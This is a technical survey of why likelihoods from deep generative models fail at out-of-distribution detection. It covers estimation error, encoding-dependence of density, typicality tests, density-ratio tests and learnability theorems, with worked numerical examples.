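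In their numerical example, the training distribution is uniform over a million images, and a separate set contains 10,000 OOD images. An exact model gives every in-distribution image a log-probability of −13.8155. If 1% of the probability is instead spread evenly over the OOD set, each OOD image has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left to each in-distribution image. The AUROC drops from 100% to zero, while the log-probability of the in-distribution images drops only to −13.8255. If the OOD set has 100 images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the in-distribution log-probability drops by only 0.0001 nats.

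The example also shows that steady progress in fit can be misleading. With 100 OOD images, the AUROC is zero whether a model misplaces half of its probability on them or 0.02%, but it is 100% if the model misplaces 0.005%. The AUROC therefore stays at zero for almost all of the improvement in likelihood and rises to 100% within the last ten-thousandth of a nat or so.

Real image collections would behave like this if the OOD images filled a much smaller volume than the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for house numbers and digits, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one, though they admit it is hard to check. A small volume would explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate house numbers despite assigning them such high densities, since the total probability of the region would be negligible.

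An experiment by Kim and Yoon is consistent with this. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC was very low without noise but close to 100% once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. The region of high density seems to be thin enough for slight noise to move an SVHN image out of it. Kim and Yoon explain the result by entropy, which the noise increases. The two explanations are closely related, since the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its volume.

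Zhang and colleagues also found that real networks can have nearly the same likelihood but differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution data. They trained five copies of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on FashionMNIST by maximum likelihood, each with a different random seed, and five more with an objective that also pushed down the probability of MNIST digits. The ordinary models averaged −1,550 nats on held-out pictures of clothes and had an AUROC of 9.7% against the digits. The others averaged −1,562 nats and had an AUROC of 100%. The difference of 12 nats is under 1%, and about twice the standard deviation between seeds. Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown with a similar objective that flows can separate such pairs of datasets. Zhang and colleagues showed that PixelCNN++ can do so with only a slightly lower likelihood, though training it to do so required examples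 of the digits.

Estimation error and inductive bias are compatible explanations. Estimation error means the fitted density is wrong, and inductive bias could explain why the error favours house numbers. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood causes the error. They point out that the KL divergence is infinite if a model gives zero density to a region where data occur, so with limited data the objective leads to densities that spread too widely.

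Theis and colleagues show a related effect by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood covers all the data but also puts a lot of probability where there is no data. Two other objectives, based on different measures of distance between distributions, produce a Gaussian that fits one cluster well and ignores the rest. The model family is the same in all three cases, so the objective can matter a lot when the family is too simple for the data. This counts against a strong reading of the architecture claim.

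### The dispute over supports

Estimation error explains the reversed rankings only if the exact density would not reverse them too. Zhang and colleagues rule out that reversal by assuming that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, so that no image could come from both. The exact CIFAR-10 density is then zero at every SVHN image, and an exact model would detect these images perfectly. They call the assumption untestable, but defend it by saying that one would not expect to draw an SVHN image from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that, under the same assumption, a perfect model would give the OOD data an average log-density of minus infinity. They suggest that poor fit may be part of the problem, since trained models do not do this.

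Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes the supports overlap, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere in pixel space. They also caution against assuming that the original distributions are completely disjoint, since intuitions about density are unreliable in high dimensions. In their view, Zhang and colleagues blame the model because they assumed disjoint supports from the start.

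Adding noise gives every image a positive density, but that density can be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 image by at least 50 levels in each of its 3,072 colour values. Its log-density under the noisy distribution is then at least 3,072 × 50² / 2, or about 3.8 million nats, below the noise's peak. A noisy CIFAR-10 photograph is on average less than 10,000 nats below that peak. The noise itself accounts for about 1,500 of these and the spread of probability over different photographs for at most 7,400, judging by Glow's score on fresh images. Noise alone is therefore not enough to give house numbers a high density under the true distribution, and an exact model would still easily separate them from CIFAR-10 photographs.

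The density that the true distribution gives to house numbers before anyone adds noise remains in dispute, and it can't be determined from the training set. None of the 50,000 training images shows a house number, so the total probability of house numbers is small, perhaps below one in ten thousand. But as the table above shows, a region with a tiny total probability can still have a very high density. If the true distribution contains such a region, the reversal is present in the true distribution as well as the model, and a better fit would preserve it.

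### Better-fitting models as detectors

Zhang and colleagues argue that if the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect out-of-distribution data better than the exact one. They consider this a reason to doubt the overlap, but they also demonstrate it with a known true density. They treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on these for only 50 epochs. On fresh samples, the true density averaged 3.45 bits per dimension and the smaller model 3.67. Yet the smaller model separated the samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. Its poor fit lowered the densities of both kinds of image, but it lowered those of the faces more.

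A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why a better fit can worsen OOD detection. The in-distribution data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only its mean μ can change. At μ = 0 the fit is exact, but the AUROC is only 85.5% because the model flags in-distribution values far to the left, where OOD values hardly ever occur. Moving μ to −1 worsens the fit by half a nat per example and raises the AUROC to 91.9%. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1% while the fit worsens without limit.

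The improvement depends on knowing where the OOD data are. If they had a mean of −2 instead, the model with μ = −1 would do no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no detector does better than chance against every OOD distribution.

Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in trained image models. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA, then measured the likelihood of held-out faces and the AUROC against CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVP had reached an AUROC of only 67.7% on this pair of datasets. The flows with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, and the AUROC rose with the likelihood at first but eventually fell. Flows of different sizes differ in more than fit, so something else could have caused the fall. The result also doesn't contradict the KL argument, since none of these flows is likely to be near the exact density.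 But it shows that engineers can't rely on likelihood to pick the best detector from the models they have.

Li and colleagues' other experiment changes the fit more directly. They took the internal features that ResNet-50, an image classifier, computes for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and modelled them with a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, centred on the class averages and with a covariance estimated from the data. They then moved the covariance gradually towards the identity matrix, which ignores differences in spread between features and correlations among them. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet images fell, while the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, rose steadily. The features and class centres stayed the same, so the worse covariance must have caused the better detection. However, these features come from a classifier trained to tell classes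 apart, and the same may not hold for densities over raw pixels.

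## Why even the exact density depends on how the data are represented

Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the density a model assigns to an input would still depend on how the data are represented. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume a group of inputs fills depends on which numbers describe them. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density can fail to identify anomalies even when the true density is known exactly.

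### Re-encoding the same inputs

Le Lan and Dinh begin their argument with classification. An image file is only one way to describe a scene. Encrypting the file does not change whether the scene contains a cat, and a perfect classifier for the original files would also be perfect for the encrypted ones if it decrypted them first. With limited data, the format may well influence what a network learns, but they expect that influence to vanish as data and capacity grow without limit.

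They likewise hold that, with unlimited data and capacity, an anomaly detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous invertible re-encoding. Such a re-encoding loses no information, so it describes the same event, and they treat being anomalous as a property of the event.

Density violates this principle. By the same change-of-variables formula that flows use, a re-encoding f divides the original density p_X by the factor by which f stretches space near x, so the re-encoded inputs have the density

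p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a workshop cuts square tiles whose side x is between 0 and 1 metre, with density 2x, so large tiles are more common than small ones. One clerk records the side, another the area x², and a third the square of the area, x⁴. Each number determines the other two, but the three have different densities.

| Side of the tile | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
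|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities would pick out the small tile from the first clerk's records, the large tile from the third clerk's, and nothing from the second clerk's. The probabilities are the same in all three records, with 1% of tiles having a side below 0.1. But in the third clerk's records, this 1% falls within an interval of length 0.0001, so its density is very high.

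The effect adds up over the many values of an image. Squaring colour values that run from 0 to 1 darkens the picture but is easy to undo. It divides the density by 2x for each value x. The log-density of an image with every value at 0.25 therefore rises by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, per value relative to an image with every value at 0.75. Over 3,072 values the gain is about 3,400 nats, which is larger than the gap of about 2,300 nats that Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

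Re-encoding subtracts the same amount, log |det ∂f/∂x|, from every model's log-density for a given input, so the model with the highest training likelihood stays the same. But the amount differs between inputs, so their ranking by density can change.

### From a uniform density to any ranking

A continuous invertible map called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement turns any strictly positive density on a convex set into a uniform one, so the second clerk's result is not limited to tiles. In one dimension, the map replaces each value with its percentile, as when a doctor records that a child is taller than 97% of children the same age. In higher dimensions, it replaces each coordinate with its percentile among inputs that share the preceding coordinates. The stretching factor then equals p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere, and all inputs get the same score.

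Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further. Take any strictly positive density p on a convex set, and any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Then there is a continuous invertible map f under which the density at f(x) is exactly s(x). The map leaves every coordinate alone except the last, x_D, which it replaces with

∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

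The map stretches volume by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. For the tiles, choosing s(x) = 1 gives the map to area, and choosing s(x) = 1/(2x²) gives the map to area squared. The scores need not integrate to one over the original inputs, because the map also changes the volume those inputs fill.

One can mislead a detector by choosing a ball of normal inputs that holds less than half of the probability, and setting the score to 0.1 inside it and 1 outside, with a smooth transition at the edge. A density threshold will then reject the inputs in the ball and accept everything else, including every true anomaly.

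The proposition requires a density that is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, and they reply that re-encoding cannot move an input from outside the support to inside it.

### Swapping two inputs without changing the distribution

Fixing the distribution in advance, roughly as flows do when they map data to a standard Gaussian, is not enough to avoid the problem. Proposition 2 shows that for any strictly positive density on a convex set of two or more dimensions, and any two points in the set's interior, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps the densities of the two points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

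The proof builds the map in four steps:

- The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement turns the distribution into a uniform one on a cube.
- A linear stretch, at right angles to the line between the two points, makes room for a ball that is centred on their midpoint and contains both.
- A twist rotates each shell of the ball by an angle that depends on its radius. The shell that holds the two points makes a half-turn, so they change places, and the rotation fades to nothing at the edge of the ball. Rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform.
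- Undoing the stretch and the rearrangement restores the original distribution, with the two points exchanged.

The result requires at least two dimensions because the twist rotates points in a plane. On a line, the only continuous invertible maps that preserve a distribution are the identity and, at most, one map that reverses the order.

Suppose a flow turns photographs into perfect Gaussian noise. Adding the map from Proposition 2 at the end gives another invertible function that also does this, but it may swap the positions of a photograph near the centre of the Gaussian and one far out. A detector that uses the density of the noise would then switch which of the two photographs it flags as out-of-distribution.

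### White pixels and dark grey pixels

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with single pixels, each described by three colour values. They draw 15,625 pixels from a mixture of white, near-black and a slightly lighter dark grey, and arrange them in a square. Each colour in the mixture is a uniform distribution over a cube in colour space.

| Colour | Range of each value | Expected number of pixels | Volume of the cube | Density |
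|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 0 to 10 | 15,608 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 255 to 256 | 16 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A person looking at the square sees a few white dots on black and would call the white pixels anomalous. The exact density is the same for white and near-black, because the near-black pixels are a thousand times as numerous but spread over a thousand times the volume. A density detector therefore accepts the white pixels and flags the dark grey ones, which a person can barely tell from black.

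These figures use a white fraction of 1/1001. Le Lan and Dinh's published article has 1001⁻³, about one in a billion, but this must be a mistake. It would give white by far the lowest density of any colour, whereas they report equal densities of about 0.001 for white and near-black.

The dark grey pixels are both the rarest and the lowest in density, but the white pixels stand out most to the eye. Re-encoding the data can make density match visual contrast. Stretching the top level of the brightness scale to ten times its width increases the white cube's volume to 1,000 and reduces its density to 0.000001, the lowest of the three.

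Le Lan and Dinh admit that engineers rarely re-encode data to confuse a detector. But every image has already gone through transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to reproduce the "Shirley card", a reference photograph for calibrating colour, and CIFAR-10 consists of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Replacing pixels with a few meaningful variables, such as an object's type and size, would not be enough either, since Proposition 1 also applies to those variables.

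### The typical set

Another way to use the exact density is to check whether an input's density is typical of the distribution, rather than whether it is high. The standard illustration is a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Its density is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of d independent squares that average 1 each, so nearly all samples lie at a distance close to √d. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.4, and the distance varies by only about 0.7. The log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample, but samples practically never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shells further out.

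The typical set contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average. A sequence of N inputs is typical if the mean of −log p(x) is within a small ε of the entropy H(p). The probability that a random sequence is typical approaches one as N grows. For a single draw from the Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The inputs that satisfy it form a thin shell at radius √d, which excludes the origin.

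Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, noted that likelihood does not account for the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for batches of inputs. The test estimates the entropy as the average of −log p(x) over the training set, then takes the absolute difference between this estimate and the same average over the batch. They drew many batches of the same size from held-out data and set the threshold so that the difference was below it for 99% of them. Because the difference is absolute, the test flags a batch whether its average log density is too high or too low.

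With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But the test cannot work when the two sets of inputs have the same average log-density. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 NotMNIST letters. With a Glow trained on faces, the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could have separated them.

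Most users need to judge one input at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to score a single image, by its likelihood and by how far that likelihood is from the median likelihood of the in-distribution images. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for models that predict an image pixel by pixel. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

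| Training images | OOD images | Low likelihood | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 16 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 88 | 77 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 15 | 78 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 82 | 84 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 5 | 93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 55 |

Measuring the distance from the median repairs the reversals, though often only partly, and it makes detection worse for the CIFAR-10 model against faces. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (2023) still calls the performance of typicality-based methods unsatisfactory. The improvements are also weak evidence that the typical set is the right concept. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model wrongly gives house numbers high densities, those densities will be far from the training average, so the test may only be compensating for a badly estimated density.

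### Typical in what respect

The typicality test uses the log-density, so it also depends on the encoding. After the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, every input has a log-density of 0, which is also the average, so the test accepts everything. The test also fails on the ball from Proposition 1. When the ball contains less than half of the probability, the average log-density is closer to the value outside the ball, so the test rejects the normal inputs in the ball and accepts the anomalies.

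Even the Gaussian illustration depends on a choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh rewrite the Gaussian in hyperspherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the origin and a set of angles. This multiplies the density by r to the power d − 1 and a factor that depends on the angles, so the density goes to zero near the origin and, for given angles, peaks close to r = √d. A detector that flags low-density points would therefore flag points near the origin in these coordinates but accept them in Cartesian coordinates.

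appliedAI TransferLab, which reviews machine learning papers, adds that a small region around the origin is in fact more probable than any region of equal volume in the shell. What makes the origin unusual is its length, and treating length as the relevant feature is a decision about which inputs count as similar.

Li and colleagues show that the origin, though extremely atypical by its norm, ‖x‖, looks typical by the average of its d coordinates. That average is almost always close to 0 for a Gaussian sample, and at the origin it is exactly 0. Conversely, a point whose coordinates are all 1 has a norm of exactly √d, which is typical, but in 3,072 dimensions its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. For a Gaussian, the definition of the typical set does use the norm rather than the average, but only because the density depends on the norm, and the density depends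 on how the data are encoded.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found that two notions of typicality disagreed. Besides their main test, they tried one that used only the distance of the noise vector g(x) from the shell at radius √d. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of ten, the main test flagged every batch of MNIST digits and 69% of the batches of NotMNIST letters. The distance test flagged none of the MNIST batches and all of the NotMNIST batches.

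An input can also have the right norm and still be plainly abnormal. Wang and colleagues describe a sequence made by picking two numbers whose squares add up to 2 and repeating the pair. Its norm is exactly √d, so the test accepts it, although random noise would never repeat like this.

Zhang and colleagues question the preference for the typical set with an example that does not involve densities. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is flipped 100 times. The typical sequences have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, yet it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. If the case for the typical set is that it is small and contains nearly all of the probability, the new set is slightly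 better. The typical set is distinctive in that its members are all about equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this property.

### Dogs, cats and the level of detail

Renaming discrete items does not change their probabilities, so the constructions with stretched volumes no longer apply. But someone still has to decide what counts as one item. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the animals are dogs and all breeds of a species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. A model that captures these frequencies perfectly assigns any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat's.

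This ranking is useless to a user who wants to find other animals or objects, because a labrador is no more foreign to the data than a Siamese cat. Counting only the categories "dog" and "cat" gives each a probability of 0.5 and removes the problem. But a breeder looking for rare breeds would need the detailed frequencies. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should model a coarser description of the input, one that keeps the differences that matter to the user and ideally no others. They admit that such a description may be hard to specify even when the user's definition of OOD is known.

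Merging breeds into species discards information, so it is not one of the invertible re-encodings in Le Lan and Dinh's principle. Those re-encodings can change the ranking without losing any detail, and the choice of which details to ignore can change it too.

### When the encoding carries knowledge

Density depends on the encoding as a matter of mathematics, but it is much less clear whether a detector should ignore the encoding. appliedAI TransferLab reports that the ICLR conference rejected an earlier version of the paper mainly because the reviewers did not accept the principle that it should, and TransferLab agrees that this requirement is too strong.

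Its thought experiment concerns particles whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Scientists know that the states are uniformly distributed except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high as elsewhere, and they want to find that interval. Their instrument can only compare two particles and report which has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that are lower. This fraction is the particle's percentile. Percentiles are uniformly distributed whichever interval is the sparse one, so no amount of data will reveal that interval.

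Even with a perfect instrument, an invariant detector could not reliably find the sparse interval. Suppose there are ten intervals. The sparse one covers the lowest 5.3% of percentiles if it comes first and the highest 5.3% if it comes last. Converting the states to percentiles gives the same uniform data in both cases, so the detector must flag the same percentiles in both and cannot be right both times. A detector that uses the density of the original states would find the interval easily. Requiring invariance discards the scientists' knowledge that equal distances on the original scale are comparable.

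People choose many measurement scales using knowledge of this kind. An engineer records a bolt's diameter in millimetres because a deviation of 2 mm affects whether the bolt fits, and could reasonably object if someone replaced the diameters with percentiles. Le Lan and Dinh's principle is therefore too strong as a general rule. But this objection justifies a density detector only when there is a reason to trust the scale. The colour values of a photograph record the brightness of points on a screen, and equal steps in them have no known relation to how strange the scene is. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such prior knowledge explicit, for example by dividing the density by that of a second distribution, which cancels the effect of the encoding.

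## Why detection requires an assumption about the outliers

In a detector, the second density describes the outliers, the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is supposed to catch. Dividing by it therefore requires an assumption about how the outliers are distributed. The term "out-of-distribution" does not provide one, because it covers every distribution except the one behind the training data.

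Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many sets of inputs contain 95% of the training distribution. A detector could accept any one of these sets and flag every input outside it, and its false alarm rate would be 5%. The table lists the share of outliers that three such detectors catch when the in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Inputs flagged | Outliers from N(2, 1) | Outliers from N(−2, 1) | Outliers within 0.05 of 0 |
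|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 51.6% | 51.6% | 0% |
| Above 1.645 | 63.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 100% |

The detector in the top row applies a threshold to the density. Each of the other detectors outperforms it on some outliers, and which outliers will appear cannot be determined from the training data.

### The best test between two known distributions

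If the in-distribution data have a known density p and the outliers a known density q, the best test follows from a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most outliers flags the inputs whose ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches outliers in proportion to q(x). When the false alarm rate is fixed, it is therefore best to flag the regions with the most outliers per false alarm first.

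The same ratio, q(x)/p(x), ranks inputs by how likely they are to be outliers. If a share π of all inputs are outliers, then by Bayes' rule the probability that x is an outlier is πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)). This probability rises with the ratio for any π between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues conclude that p(x) is the wrong quantity to use, since in general it carries no information about the ratio.

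If q is constant, ranking inputs by q(x)/p(x) is the same as ranking them by 1/p(x), so the best test flags the inputs with the lowest density. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, therefore describe a density threshold as optimal when the outliers are uniformly distributed, and they say that most work on the subject implicitly assumes this. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) also thresholds the density, so its implied reference distribution, which represents the outliers, is uniform.

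A uniform reference distribution over images gives every combination of colour values the same density, so nearly every image drawn from it looks like television static. Neyman and Pearson's result therefore guarantees that thresholding the exact density of photographs is the best way to tell photographs from static, but it doesn't guarantee that this is the best way to tell them from pictures of house numbers.

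The ratio does not change when someone re-encodes the inputs, because re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor. Suppose the outliers in the tile workshop have uniformly distributed sides. A tile with a side of 0.1 then has a ratio of 5 in all three clerks' records (1/0.2 for the side, 5/1 for the area and 250/50 for the area squared). A plain density threshold implicitly treats the outliers as uniform in whatever quantity the clerk records. Tiles with uniform sides do not have uniform areas, so the threshold implies a different reference distribution for each clerk.

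Scott and Blanchard also show how to avoid guessing q. They assume the engineer has a second, unlabelled sample in which an unknown share π of the inputs are outliers. The density of this sample is (1 − π)p + πq. Dividing by p gives (1 − π) + πq/p, which ranks inputs in the same order as q/p. The engineer can therefore train a classifier to separate the clean sample from the mixed one, without knowing which inputs in the mixed sample are outliers.

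The method needs real outliers in the mixed sample and is fragile when they are rare. Scott and Blanchard's bound on the detector's error grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the proportion of outliers in the mixed sample, so with 1% outliers the classifier's error can be multiplied by 100. With no outliers, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions and may learn anything. To guard against this, Scott and Blanchard add a few uniformly distributed points to the mixed sample, which brings back the uniform reference distribution when the sample contains few or no real outliers.

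### Outliers on one side or the other

The density ratio explains why a worse fit improved detection in Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the in-distribution data follow N(0, 1) and the outliers N(2, 1). The ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio of the outlier density to the in-distribution density grows with x, so the best detector gives larger values higher outlier scores. Its AUROC is the probability that a random outlier exceeds a random in-distribution value. The difference between the two is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(√2), or 92.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below z. Even the best detector can't reach 100%, because the two distributions overlap.

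The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0 instead. An outlier b is farther from 0 than an in-distribution value a when b² > a², which happens when b − a and b + a have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, each with mean 2 and variance 2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(√2)² + Φ(−√2)² = 0.849 + 0.006, or 85.5%.

A model with mean μ has a log-density of μx − x²/2 plus a constant. As μ goes to minus infinity, the first term dominates and the model's ranking approaches the best one, in which smaller numbers are always more familiar. No density can produce exactly that ranking, because it would have to keep rising towards the left and its integral would be infinite.

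If the outliers follow N(−2, 1) instead, the one-sided ranking that was best has an AUROC of Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. The true density still scores 85.5% because it is symmetric about 0. When outliers come from the two sides equally often, the one-sided ranking averages 50%, and the true density is the best detector because the ratio q/p = e⁻² cosh(2x) grows with the distance from 0. A density threshold is therefore justified for any reference where q/p falls steadily as p rises, not only for a uniform one.

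### Every detector has a blind spot

For any detector, one can construct a distribution whose inputs it never flags. Suppose the detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, and let Q be the training distribution restricted to the inputs it does not flag. Q has density p(x)/0.95 on those inputs and zero elsewhere, so it differs from the training distribution. The detector catches none of Q's inputs, whereas flagging inputs at random at the same rate would catch 5% of them. For the detector in the top row of the table, Q is the Gaussian cut off at −1.96 and 1.96.

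The construction works whether the detector is a density model, a classifier or a human inspector, because it uses only the list of inputs the detector flags. A detector without false alarms is no safer, because it misses any narrower selection of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related theorem that covers every threshold at once. They consider a detector that gives each input a score, which it may compute from the exact training density. The theorem assumes that, with positive probability, several inputs remain possible once the score is known. There are then distributions other than the training distribution for which "the test has power equal to the false positive rate". The detector flags outliers from these distributions exactly as often as in-distribution inputs, so its AUROC is 50%.

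The proof keeps the distribution of scores fixed and changes only how probability is divided among inputs with the same score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose log-density depends only on the distance from the origin. They flip the sign of a sample's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have opposite signs. All the points then lie in two of the four quadrants, which is easy to see in a plot. Their distances from the origin have not changed, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can separate them from ordinary samples.

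The theorem shows only that each detector does badly on some distribution of outliers, and a different detector may handle that distribution well. For example, a detector that flags every point whose coordinates have the same sign would catch all the flipped samples but also wrongly flag half of the ordinary ones, for an AUROC of 75%. It would do badly on other outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after someone has specified which outliers matter.

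### Learning to detect from familiar examples alone

Detection doesn't require knowing q if outliers never fall inside the support of the training distribution, as Zhang and colleagues assume for house numbers and CIFAR-10. But a real detector has to learn the support from a finite number of examples.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a learner can detect outliers after seeing only in-distribution examples. They consider a collection of pairs, each with an in-distribution source and an outlier source. The learner knows the collection but sees examples only from the in-distribution source of one pair. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available decision rule as the examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

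If the collection contains every possible pair of inlier and outlier distributions, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. The two distributions may overlap, and the best decision in the overlap depends on how common outliers are in that region, which cannot be determined from the training examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a 2024 extension by Fang, Li and colleagues, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC in place of the error rate.

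Fang and colleagues show that, even with disjoint supports, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but any image the learner has not seen might be an outlier, so the safe rule is to accept only images from the training set, as the empirical distribution does. Learning this way could take a number of examples comparable to the number of possible images, which is about 10 to the power 7,398 for images with 3,072 colour values.

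The paper also shows that detection is learnable under stronger conditions. When the collection contains only finitely many in-distribution sources and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single rule can be close to optimal both on that source and on every outlier source that might accompany it. If outliers always stay at least some fixed distance from the in-distribution support, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds on a closed and bounded input space, provided the in-distribution classes are themselves learnable. The paper advises against expecting one algorithm to work in every setting.

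Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability requires that a number of examples fixed in advance be enough for every pair. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. They also study a looser, non-uniform version, in which the learner draws examples until it meets a stopping rule, so the number can depend on the source. The table gives their results for data described by real numbers.

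| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the in-distribution support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Yes | If the in-distribution support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and the in-distribution support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
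| The same, and the in-distribution data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the in-distribution and outlier supports are more than τ apart, the learner draws a ball of radius τ around each example and accepts any point inside a ball. No outlier can lie in these balls, and with enough examples they cover nearly all of the in-distribution data. If the supports are convex, the learner accepts everything in the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. If the outliers' density f changes gradually, meaning that it is Hölder continuous and satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ with known constants C and γ, then it must be small near every in-distribution example because it is zero at the example itself.

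Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a sufficiently simple class of rules contains a perfect one. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and every outlier is the number that the perfect rule excludes. These rules are about as simple as rules can be, but a learner cannot tell from in-distribution examples which number to exclude.

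The relaxed definition makes detection possible in more cases, but every positive result in the table still restricts where outliers may fall, and the user has to supply constants such as τ. The number of examples needed can also be impractically large for images. If the data fill a region in all 3,072 dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of balls needed to cover it by about 2 to the power 3,072. Real photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, but relying on this adds another assumption.

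### Are natural outliers easier?

Worst-case theorems may have little bearing on ordinary use. Outliers there are not limited to the CIFAR-10 photographs that a given detector accepts, or made by flipping the signs of coordinates to keep a score unchanged. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the samples are closer to an average case than to the worst one.

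This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems predict that detection will fail, but it is weaker when someone is trying to evade the detector. A fraudster who learns which payments a bank accepts will make only those, so the distribution of fraudulent payments will be close to the restricted distribution Q. Even without an adversary, "natural" is too vague to replace a reference distribution. House numbers are natural images, yet flows trained on CIFAR-10 failed to detect them as outliers. Even if detection is learnable for such a pair of distributions, the algorithm that succeeds need not be a density threshold.

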